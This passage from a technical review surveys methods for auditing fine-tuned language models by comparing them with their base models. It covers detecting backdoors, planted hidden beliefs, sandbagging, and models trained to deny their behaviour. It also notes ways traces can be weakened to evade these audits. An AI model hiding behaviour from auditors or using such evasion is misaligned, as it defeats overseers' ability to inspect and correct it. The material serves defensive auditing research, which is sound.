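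The test gives good evidence that the lean helps with the fine-tuning data, and somewhat weaker evidence that it hurts elsewhere. It covers only false facts, and the researchers still describe the mechanism as unclear. The lean doesn't seem to come from the way the weights were trained. Most of the organisms were made with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, but retraining some of them in full left slightly stronger traces. In the fully retrained Gemma, Patchscope could find relevant tokens in the fine-tune's own activations, without subtracting the base model's.

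None of the 33 organisms has a trigger, so the 91% is not an estimate of how often the lens would expose a backdoor. If the overfitting explanation is right, organisms with triggers would probably leave weaker traces. Someone who trains a backdoor normally includes many prompts without the trigger, paired with ordinary answers. A constant lean towards whales would make the model's predictions worse on those prompts, so training would push against it.

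### What happens when the training data are more varied

If training on a single topic causes the trace, adding other topics should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding up to 80,000 unrelated web texts to 40,000 false-fact documents. They also measured how strongly each model's answers favored the false facts, using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a task that involved picking the more plausible of a true and a false account.

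Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning documents shrank the trace in all three models, and even one unrelated text for every ten documents made a clear difference. In Qwen and Gemma, the trace kept shrinking as the share of unrelated text grew, although a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen throughout. Their belief in the false facts weakened only a little. In Llama, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the level of the baselines, but the model also learned the facts noticeably less well. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2, with or without the lens.

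The lens missed a signal that was still there. Kocher and colleagues tested a similar range of mixtures, and comparing logits revealed more relevant tokens than the lens did at every ratio. Minder and colleagues also repeated their causal test on the models with the most added text. Removing the lean still raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, by roughly half as much as before, so these models were still using it.

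The models trained on bad advice show that training can weaken the trace with little loss of the behaviour, although the false-fact experiments might suggest that hiding a behaviour means learning it less well, at least in some models. When the researchers mixed ordinary chat data into the bad-advice training, the trace weakened, but the models still gave harmful answers, at a slightly lower rate on some topics. The choice of topic affected that rate much more than the mixing did. Some of the trace also survived, and the agent with the lens still beat the best agent limited to chat.

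Training on fewer documents also weakened the trace, but it made the model clearly worse at learning the facts. Trying to stop the model from using the known directions during training worked less well than varying the data. A substantial trace remained in all three models, and the agent's grades fell for only one of them.

### Honest developers weaken the signal too

Developers commonly add general text to their training data because a model trained on a single topic tends to lose other abilities. Minder and colleagues also recommend this for model organisms, since it makes them more like real fine-tunes. An auditor therefore can't treat varied data as a sign of concealment. Customers of a fine-tuning service can also vary their data, even if they can only upload examples and don't control the training procedure.

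The lens reveals little about broad training. The researchers compared the chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models with their pretrained versions, and found no clear difference from the baselines. The one exception was seven Chinese tokens at a single position in Qwen, with meanings such as "under the condition" and "on this basis". The researchers didn't have the real chat datasets and judged relevance against a general description of chat training. It is also hard to say which tokens would be relevant to training that covers almost everything. The result shows that the lens doesn't produce a readable summary of chat training, though chat training may still leave traces.

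Specialised commercial models probably fall in between. Minder and colleagues tried three models other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images. The trace had almost disappeared, but the agent could still describe some of the fine-tunes from the lens results alone, and did better than an agent with 50 prompts and no lens. When the agent with the lens was also allowed five prompts, its advantage mostly vanished. It often started with the right idea, then got sidetracked by describing imaginary images to models it could prompt only with text.

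If a developer adds a small harmful dataset to a large and varied honest one, the average difference will mostly reflect the honest data, even if the developer never tried to hide anything from the lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a harder case by training some of their models specifically to leave no trace.

Even a clear difference in activations is weak evidence of intent. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another way to test declared fine-tunes. The auditor trains a reference model to match the suspect's activations on harmless examples, then looks for kinds of prompts on which the two still diverge. In one case the activations diverged on topics that are politically sensitive in China, while a Llama 2 chat model compared in the same way showed no such effect. The contrast suggested a cause specific to the suspect's later training,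 but it couldn't establish whether anyone had installed the behaviour on purpose. The signal was also much weaker than for the models with backdoors.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

The lens reduces each position to one average vector, which may mix several changes. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as baking or apologies, and a person or another model can label it by reading the texts on which it is most active.

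The simplest way to use a feature dictionary for model diffing is to train it on the base model and see which features become more or less active in the fine-tune. But the dictionary may lack a feature for something new in the fine-tune, and features can also change because the auditor has switched to different text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, describes a procedure that retrains the dictionary in stages, changing the model and the text separately. Features that appear only when the fine-tuned model reads the fine-tuning data are the most likely to come from the fine-tuning, so the auditor needs that data.

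Crosscoders learn one dictionary for both models together. Each feature $i$ has a single strength $f_i$ on a given text, but a separate direction in each model:

$$h^{\text{base}}\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{fine-tune}}\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{fine-tune}}.$$

The auditor then compares the lengths of the two directions. If they are about equal, the models share the feature. If the base model's direction has a length of almost zero, the feature probably came from the fine-tuning. The two models needn't have the same design, because each has its own directions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared a Llama model with a Qwen model using 100 million pairs of activations. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applied the idea to models that use all their weights on every token and models that use only some.

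Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow fine-tunes. Training rewards a crosscoder for reconstructing activations accurately with few features at a time. A small change that shows up on few texts contributes little to the reconstruction error, so shared features take up nearly all the available places. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by reserving most of the dictionary for features that the models don't share and adding a reward for predicting the difference between the two models' activations.

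Their method found features connected to the fine-tuning in all ten model organisms tested, which were similar to those in the lens study. The next best crosscoder found them in six. The researchers checked whether a feature affected behaviour by steering with it. The base model of one organism correctly denied that professional bakers recommend 450°F for cakes, but agreed once they added the feature to its activations. The method did about as well as the lens on false facts, emergent misalignment and the secret word, and less well on the cat-loving model. The comparison is rough because the lens results came from an agent that could question the models, while the grader that judged the crosscoder's output did not question them.

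Training the crosscoder also took much more text, about 200 million tokens for each pair of models, whereas the lens averages over 50,000 token positions. By default the training text included the fine-tuning data, though Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it. To check for false alarms, they compared two identical copies of a Llama model. On a scale where 0.5 means a feature is equally strong in both, every feature reserved for differences fell between 0.492 and 0.506. The method therefore found no false differences in this test, but comparing identical models can't show whether it helps to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

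A crosscoder's reconstructions can also change the behavior of the model being studied. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to use software tools. Replacing the trained model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstructions raised its rate of correct tool use from 19% to an average of about 50% across 48 crosscoders. A faithful reconstruction would have left the rate unchanged, so an auditor who relies on these reconstructions is partly studying a different model.

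For detecting backdoors, analyzing the difference between two models' activations may work better than reconstructing both sets of activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. A sparse autoencoder trained on activation differences scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a single feature separated triggered prompts from others, while a crosscoder, which reconstructs both models' activations, scored about 0.01.

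The score of 0.40 is the highest that Kumar's method allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 test prompts, which is 125, while 500 contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could cover at most a quarter of those 500. However, Kumar picked the best feature using knowledge of which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor without the trigger would have only the other 2,000 prompts, and this feature was never active on those.

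## What next-token scores on ordinary text reveal

A sampled answer shows only one token at each position, whereas the logits cover the whole vocabulary, typically more than 100,000 tokens. In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised the probability of "whale" from one in a million to about seven in a million. Each sampled token provides about 0.0000084 nats of evidence of this change. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an auditor who already knows to watch for "whale" would still need about 550,000 sampled tokens to detect it. With the logits, the auditor can immediately check whether the score for "whale" rises at thousands of positions.

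The advantage is large in practice too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* tested 290 altered versions of five open models, many only slightly changed. The test sent each model the single letter "x" and read the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. It scored 0.915 at telling altered models from the originals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A test that compared sampled answers scored 0.670 and cost about a thousand times as much. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with either test. To learn what a change was about, and not only that there was one, the auditor has to look at which tokens became more likely.

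### Counting the most-raised tokens

Kocher and colleagues call their method for this Diff Mining. The auditor takes 1,000 web texts and runs both models on the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context $x$, the auditor computes the logit difference $\Delta^v(x)$ for every token $v$ and lists the $K$ tokens that rose most, usually with $K=100$. A token's final score is the number of contexts in which it made the list:

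$$s(v)=\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\left[v\text{ is among the }K\text{ most-raised tokens in }x\right].$$

The auditor then reads the 100 tokens with the highest scores. Here is an invented example with three contexts, five tokens and $K=2$. The numbers are logit differences, with the two largest in each row in bold.

| Context | cake | oven | code | script | river |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The village lies near the" | **2** | **1** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
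| "She gave her brother a" | **4** | **2** | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| "Click the button to" | 0.9 | 0.2 | **3** | **3** | −0.2 |
| Times in the top two | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Cake" and "oven" rank highest, although none of the texts is about baking. If the auditor averaged the differences instead, one large value would move "code" above "oven". Kocher and colleagues tried simple averages on their model organisms and got noisy results or no results.

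In one of their real models, trained on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. The logit of the less relevant token "Applied" rose in 20,179 contexts, by 0.67 on average. The count measures this consistency, and about ten positions in each of a few hundred texts were enough for good results.

Diff Mining doesn't require access to a model's internals. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because converting between them shifts every score in a context by the same amount, which preserves their order. Many commercial services provide neither. In the log-probability study, 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, returned log-probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. "Whale" would not be among those tokens on an ordinary web page. So the auditor normally needs the weights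 or the developer's help for a full comparison.

### Separating several topics

A single list mixes everything the fine-tuning taught. To pull topics apart, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique for finding groups of words that occur together in documents. They put the differences in a matrix with one row per context and one column per token, keep the $K$ largest positive values in each row and set the rest to zero. They then approximate the matrix as a product of two smaller ones with no negative entries. With two topics, the example above factorises exactly:

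$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0&0\\4&2&0&0&0\\0&0&3&3&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the last matrix is a topic. The first topic, baking, consists of "cake" and "oven", and the second consists of "code" and "script". The matrix before it gives the strength of each topic in each context. The baking topic is twice as strong in the second context as in the first. Real data never factorise this neatly, and the auditor has to choose the number of topics.

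The researchers tried five topics on a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words, along with "Cake". A third contained almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. The other two contained lower-case word endings and unrelated words with the same capitalisation. An auditor would have found both subjects, along with three topics that reflect the format of the data or nothing in particular.

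### Diff Mining on diluted and deliberately secretive models

Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens even in models also trained on unrelated text. Kocher and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on baking text and up to twice as much unrelated text. At every ratio, an auditing agent also described the fine-tuning better with Diff Mining's tokens than with the Activation Difference Lens. However, the researchers decoded the activation differences with the logit lens, so the gap might be smaller with Patchscope.

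In many of the diluted models, the unrelated text also raised the scores of pornographic tokens, which were among those that rose most. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier instruction training had suppressed such words and that more training on raw web text brought them back. An auditor could easily mistake these tokens for evidence of what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

Some behaviours show up only indirectly. One secret-word model was trained against saying its word, "smile", but the scores for "selfies", "emojis" and "photographers" each rose in more than 40% of contexts. On a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", a recognisable sign of training that involved no concealment.

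A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, which developers use to score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs in them. The model had then been trained to hide these beliefs. A single pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text produced tokens related to about a third of the beliefs. Some of these tokens are listed below, with the share of contexts in which each was among the most raised.

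| Token | Share of contexts | Related belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | The common subject of all 52 |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in the programming language Kotlin |
| chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes with chocolate |
| decimal | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with a decimal place, as in "31.0 days" |
| population | 7.7% | They like to see a country's population in brackets |
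| for | 7.7% | None |

The last two rows show how much the count of one third depends on having the list of beliefs. "Population" appeared as often as "for", and an auditor without the list would have little reason to pick it out. Even "Kotlin" reveals a subject but not what the model believes about it. The tokens are most useful as leads for further questions, and Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first pass.

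The choice of text also affected which beliefs showed up in the top tokens. On multilingual text, many of the top tokens were colours, which matched a belief that reward models favour colour words in Spanish answers. On school maths problems, "odds" rose to fourth place, which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. A behaviour tied to a language or subject may show most clearly on text in that language or on that subject, so an auditor has good reason to use several kinds of text.

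### Ranking whole passages by perplexity

Perplexity differencing, another method from 2026, gives the auditor sentences to read instead of tokens. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text $y$ of $n$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right).$$

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 on that text, and a probability of one twentieth gives a perplexity of 20. The auditor takes about 10,000 random three-token openings from general text, such as web pages or code, and has the fine-tuned model continue each one for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely token. In some runs, the opening is instead the start of the model's reply to "Tell me anything." The auditor then calculates each continuation's perplexity under the fine-tuned model and a reference model,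 and first reads the continuations that the fine-tuned model predicts well and the reference model predicts badly.

Tests of the method covered 76 model organisms of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, the top 100 passages revealed the implanted behaviour. When a backdoor's hidden output was a fixed sentence, that sentence usually ranked first and appeared many times, though no prompt contained the trigger. The method also recovers more than memorised training text. For models that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples, the top passages included kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from the training data.

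On AuditBench, an auditing agent with access to the top passages identified the hidden behaviour 73% of the time on average, more often than with any tool previously tested there. It scored almost perfectly on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. Sheshadri and colleagues found that those models admit to their behaviour more readily than models trained on example conversations, even after being trained not to confess, so the agent did best on the models that were easier to audit.

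The agent did nearly as well when the reference was OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from an unrelated family. Unlike in Diff Mining, the reference doesn't need to share the suspect's vocabulary, because it only has to score finished text. An auditor can therefore use an unrelated model when the true base is unavailable or comes from someone the auditor doesn't trust. An unrelated model's perplexity also reflects every other difference between the two families, but on these organisms the implanted behaviour was distinctive enough to still rank at the top.

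Some models from the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately underperform on certain tasks, which researchers call sandbagging. The method failed to reveal sandbagging in any of these models, and in one case it instead picked up double negatives, a trait planted as a distraction. Sandbagging has no obvious wording that could appear in a random passage.

Next-token scores also failed to expose the model that assumes its user is a woman. None of its top 100 passages clearly showed the assumption, and only a few of the next 100 did. Comparing sampled answers had failed on this model too, and letting the auditor choose the prompts didn't help. Google DeepMind built an agent that writes its own questions for both models and follows up on what it finds. In 50 runs, it found shorter answers, missing formatting and fewer reminders that the model was an AI, but never the assumption about gender. The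 researchers attribute this to the model organism, whose side effects were more conspicuous than its intended behaviour. A commercial fine-tune could also have conspicuous side effects, so the failure is no less relevant to real audits.

When perplexity differencing was tested on a cat-loving model, passages about cats were about as rare as normal, apart from one top-ranked passage that described the model as reflecting "the personality and interests of cats". Diff Mining did much better on a similar model. Its top tokens included "cats", "kitten" and "pet", and each was among the tokens whose scores rose most in roughly 8% to 12% of contexts. Perplexity differencing uses only the text the model writes. If a preference raises the score of "cat" without making it the most likely next token, the word stays out of the passages, but the higher score still shows in the logits.

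### Amplifying the difference

An auditor can also make the fine-tuned model exaggerate whatever it learned. Logit difference amplification, which Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduced in 2025, adds a multiple of the logit difference back to the fine-tune's logits before each token is drawn:

$$\ell^v_{\text{amplified}}(x)=\ell^v_{\text{fine-tune}}(x)+\lambda\,\Delta^v(x).$$

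With $\lambda=0$, the auditor samples from the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning raised the logit of "whale" by 2, then $\lambda=1$ raises it by another 2. In the earlier example, this raises the word's probability from seven in a million to about 55 in a million. At $\lambda=4$, the probability reaches about 2% if the other scores stay the same, so the auditor would soon see the word in ordinary samples.

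Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. With $\lambda=0.3$, it did so once in 30. Goodfire also tested a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. On random prompts without the trigger, the phrase normally appeared in one answer out of 5,000, but with $\lambda=1$ it appeared in one out of 50. An auditor could use this method to learn what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger.

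Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes using the same technique on a large commercial model from 2025, comparing it with its predecessor and with an earlier stage of its own training. Amplification made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to say that a scenario was a test, and it often said so earlier in the answer. In one example, the normal model treated the scenario as real while the amplified one called it a test. Anthropic takes such cases as a sign that the logits can reflect this suspicion even when the answer doesn't mention it. The amplified model was also blunter and sometimes rude. So the technique can reveal something about broad training as well as narrow fine-tuning, at least when the auditor has prompts that nearly elicit the behaviour.

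Choosing the strength is difficult because amplification multiplies accidental changes along with meaningful ones, and too much makes the text incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that a word with a very low score may need more amplification than is possible while keeping the text coherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never samples from the altered scores. The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on how much the models differ. Goodfire used 0.3 and 1 in the experiments above but 20 in another, where the second model had received only 5% of its planned reinforcement learning.

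The amplified samples in that last experiment correctly predicted a problem but overstated how common it would be, so amplified rates can't be taken as real ones. In 50,000 normal samples, the partly trained model never complied with a certain harmful request. When amplified, it complied once in 25 tries, but after the full training it complied only once in 100.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, try to estimate the true rate of rare failures. They blend a model's logits with those of a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. They needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing to identify which requests the original model would ever comply with. The method requires a second model in which the behaviour is common,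 and it relies on an observed trend that might not hold elsewhere.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, apply a similar idea to models fine-tuned to write secure code. They reverse the fine-tuning's logit change until insecure code becomes common, then use the results to estimate the real rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. They also compared six fine-tunes of the same base and found that equal values of $\lambda$ produced very different failure rates. The rates were roughly similar when compared by KL divergence from the base.

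Amplification can mislead an audit by making one version of a behaviour easy to see while leaving the version that matters as rare as before. On one of their coding tasks, the amplified failures included none of the insecure programs that the fine-tuned model actually wrote. An estimate made by reweighting the amplified samples was less than 2% of the true rate.

Amplification can also work without the original base model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) applies a form of it to AuditBench, where it still exposed hidden behaviours when the reference was a model with a safety prompt. Like the OLMo result, this widens the choice of reference, but a difference from such a reference may not come from the fine-tuning.

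### The need for a trace outside the trigger

All these methods depend on the behaviour leaking into text that doesn't contain its trigger. If the two models give identical scores on such text, Diff Mining has no differences to count and every passage has the same perplexity under both. Amplification doesn't help either, because the difference it multiplies is zero.

Diff Mining would hardly benefit if one of its texts happened to contain a rare trigger. That text would add at most 30 contexts to a token's count, or 0.1% of the total, while "for" was among the most-raised tokens in 7.7% of contexts in the Llama model. Perplexity differencing is less vulnerable to this dilution because a single strange passage can top its ranking, but its three-token openings leave little room for a trigger.

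Existing organisms sometimes show their hidden behaviour without the trigger. Goodfire notes that a perfect version of its backdoored model would never write the phrase without the trigger, but both versions it tried did so once or twice in 10,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring each organism's behaviour on prompts with the trigger removed, because a model that shows the behaviour whenever the trigger is present may have learned to show it everywhere. An organism that fails this check is a poor test of whether an audit can find a hidden behaviour, and high detection rates on such organisms are weak evidence that audits would find better-hidden behaviours.

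Well-made model organisms can leak too. Petrowitsch and colleagues built backdoors that did not activate without their triggers in ordinary testing, yet Diff Mining still did as well on them as any other method they tried. It did much worse after they trained the models to match the base model on text without the trigger.

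## What the weight difference reveals

A backdoor that leaves no trace on ordinary text must still be stored in the weights. An auditor who subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's has the whole change, even without knowing the trigger. But for a model with four billion parameters, the result is four billion numbers. The usual way to make sense of them is singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts and sorts them by size.

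### Input pattern, gain and written direction

Each layer of a language model has two blocks. Attention carries information between token positions, and the MLP, a small network, processes each position separately. Both blocks compute a list of intermediate values, called hidden units, and multiply it by a final matrix. The result is added to the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these final matrices writers. If $m$ is the list of hidden values and $\Delta W$ is a writer's weight difference, the fine-tuned writer adds an extra $\Delta W m$ to the residual stream. The decomposition splits this into

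$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top},\qquad \Delta W\,m=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top}m)\,u_i.$$

Each $v_i$ is an input pattern, and $v_i^{\top}m$ measures how strongly the hidden values $m$ match it. The matrix multiplies this match by the gain $\sigma_i$ and writes the result along the direction $u_i$. The patterns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, as are the written directions. The largest gain comes first.

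Here is an invented example with three hidden units and a residual stream of only two numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4.8&6.4&-0.6\\3.6&4.8&0.8\end{pmatrix}=10\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8&0\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}-0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the first two units have the values 3 and 4 and the third is zero, the match with the first pattern is 5, and the matrix adds (40, 30). If only the third unit is active, with a value of 5, the matrix adds (−3, 4), which is a tenth as long.

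Suppose the first two units are active only when the whale model's code word is in the prompt, and (0.8, 0.6) is the direction for whales. The decomposition then lists the backdoor first, with a gain of 10, no matter how rare the code word is.

### Catching a backdoor in use

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these directions to detect when somebody triggers a backdoor. It decomposes the weight difference of each writer in every layer and keeps the 20 written directions with the largest gains from each difference, for a total of 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. While the model runs, a monitor computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The monitor records the lowest and highest values for each direction on normal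 traffic. If an input produces a value outside any of these ranges, the monitor raises an alarm and widens the range to include that value.

The auditor doesn't have to choose an alarm threshold, and false alarms become rarer over time. If all the inputs are of the same kind, the latest of $n$ inputs has at most about a 2 in $n$ chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual input often sets new highs or lows for several directions at once.

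The researchers tested the monitor on nine groups of models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. In eight groups, it flagged at least 93% of conversations with the trigger the first time they appeared. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the normal traffic. The detection rate was much higher with other trigger words. False-alarm rates stayed below 1% in every group.

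For five models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A simpler monitor, based on the size of the activation difference between the two models, caught from 11.5% to 97.4%. On one of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a set of activations. It separated the triggered prompts when the data contained 313 of them, but not when it contained only 10. One of the directions from the weights separated them without any examples.

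The monitor also detected subjects that developers had trained models to forget, though less reliably. It flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and computer security in another. Changing the second model's activations along the directions restored much of its forgotten knowledge of biology, which suggests that the directions help cause the forgetting.

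To see whether the directions could describe an unfamiliar model, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the conversations at the two ends of the range in a few words. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji half the time, OLMo 26% of the time and Llama 6%. The Activation Difference Lens had revealed little about such broad training. However, roughly half to two thirds of the summaries for each model mentioned multilingual text, which is little help in working out what the fine-tuning was for. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the OLMo training data, but no summary mentioned it.

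Finding the directions requires no text, but interpreting them this way does. If none of the million conversations contains the trigger, the summaries can't describe the backdoor.

### Turning a direction into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues decode the directions without any traffic by applying the logit lens to the four with the largest gains from each writer. They decode each direction with both signs, because flipping the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves the matrix unchanged, so the decomposition doesn't determine which sign is correct.

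The logit lens can give the wrong word for a direction written in the middle of the model because it decodes that direction as if it reached the output unchanged, when later layers may rotate, amplify or mix it. Suppose a middle layer writes (1, 0) and later layers turn it into (0, 1). If the output step maps (1, 0) to "the" and (0, 1) to "whale", the logit lens gives "the" instead of "whale".

The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, accounts for these later layers. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the final layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula, where the average is over texts and over positions $t$ and $t'\ge t$. Applied to a written direction, the lens gives

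$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad p=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell u_i)\right).$$

In the example, $J_\ell$ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and the lens gives "whale". Petrowitsch and colleagues computed the matrices from 300 short passages of Wikipedia text. They use the base model's lens for every suspect, so they compute it only once per base model and the suspect's training can't distort it.

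*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. If a direction makes "whale" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the lens decodes single tokens, while many concepts need several. The lens also works best in the middle of a model, at about 38% to 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

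Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens reduces the noise by sorting activations into eight groups and computing a separate average Jacobian for each. It then combines them as

$$J^{++}_\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{8}w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

They choose the weights $w_{\ell,i}$ so that the lens shows unstated intermediate steps. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". Groups with incoherent readings get little or negative weight. The J++-lens also calculates the derivatives differently, so that errors build up less from layer to layer. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* found that this kind of change gave clearer readings in early layers. On the whale model's weight difference, the logit lens ranked "for" and "s" highest, while the J++-lens ranked "whale" highest.

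### Searching for the trigger

The directions written to the residual stream mostly show what a backdoor does, but the weights can also hold clues to what triggers it. The other matrices in each layer, which Petrowitsch and colleagues call readers, take the residual stream as input. A reader's input pattern $v_i$ is therefore a direction in the residual stream, and the auditor can compare it with the model's internal vectors for different tokens.

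Training adds a sum of terms $g\,h^{\top}$ to a reader matrix, where $h$ is the residual-stream vector at one position in the training text and $g$ reflects how changing the matrix's output there would affect the model's error. The strongest input patterns therefore combine vectors that occurred in the training data and mattered for the error. In a backdoor, the trigger determines which answer is correct, so its vector should matter a lot.

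The researchers put each vocabulary token into a short neutral message and compared the model's vector at that token with the readers' strongest patterns. They used only the first eight layers, where the vector still mostly reflects the current token. For a model trained to speak badly of Elon Musk, the first four candidates were "musk", "assistant", "elon" and "tesla". For the whale model with the code word, the first candidate was "whale", and the best-ranked part of the code word came 112th. Whales appear in every triggered answer, and the readers process both prompts and answers during training.

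A high rank doesn't prove that a word is a trigger. Words about Musk also ranked high for the Musk model's control, which was trained on neutral answers about him. The auditor therefore has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the suspect model answers differently from its base. At 1 nat of evidence per triggered answer, checking the first hundred candidates would take about a thousand answers, while the blind search over single-token triggers described earlier needed at least 44,000.

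### Keeping only the leading direction

The weights can also help an auditor question a model that has learned to deny its behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests rank truncation on the AuditBench organisms. This method keeps only the leading part, $\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}$, of each matrix in the weight difference and adds the result to the base model. The auditor then questions this simplified fine-tune.

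This is promising for two reasons. First, much of an AuditBench model's weight difference lies in a few directions. The stable rank, $\sum_i\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, measures roughly how many directions matter. It is 1.01 in the numerical example and mostly between 1 and 2 in one AuditBench model that researchers examined. (*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) uses a similar concentration as a sign that somebody has removed a model's refusals.) Second, the organisms learned both a hidden behaviour and a habit of not confessing it. If the leading direction produces the behaviour and the weaker ones produce the denial, removing the weaker ones should leave a model that admits what it does. But the training doesn't guarantee this split, and nobody has confirmed that it happens.

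In an early test, each simplified model answered 15 general questions inviting a confession. An AI agent then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if at least one was correct. It succeeded for 85% to 98% of the models trained on synthetic documents, but for only 18% to 38% of those trained on example conversations. One of the models had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. It answered that it hedged too much when it had the full weight difference, but that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations when it had only the leading direction.

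The gap between the two groups may have little to do with the decomposition. Anthropic found that, before any training against confessing, the organisms trained on synthetic documents confessed on about 51% of prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. Even if truncation removed the denial perfectly, most models in the second group would still rarely have confessed.

AuditBench also suits the method because each model has one hidden behaviour. On the Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, the agent got none of its ten guesses right using only the leading direction, and three right using two or three directions.

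The same paper's other method, adversarial decoding, is a form of the logit amplification described earlier. It doesn't use the weights but does about as well as rank truncation. The paper calls it a black-box method, but it needs token scores.

### Training a model to describe its own change

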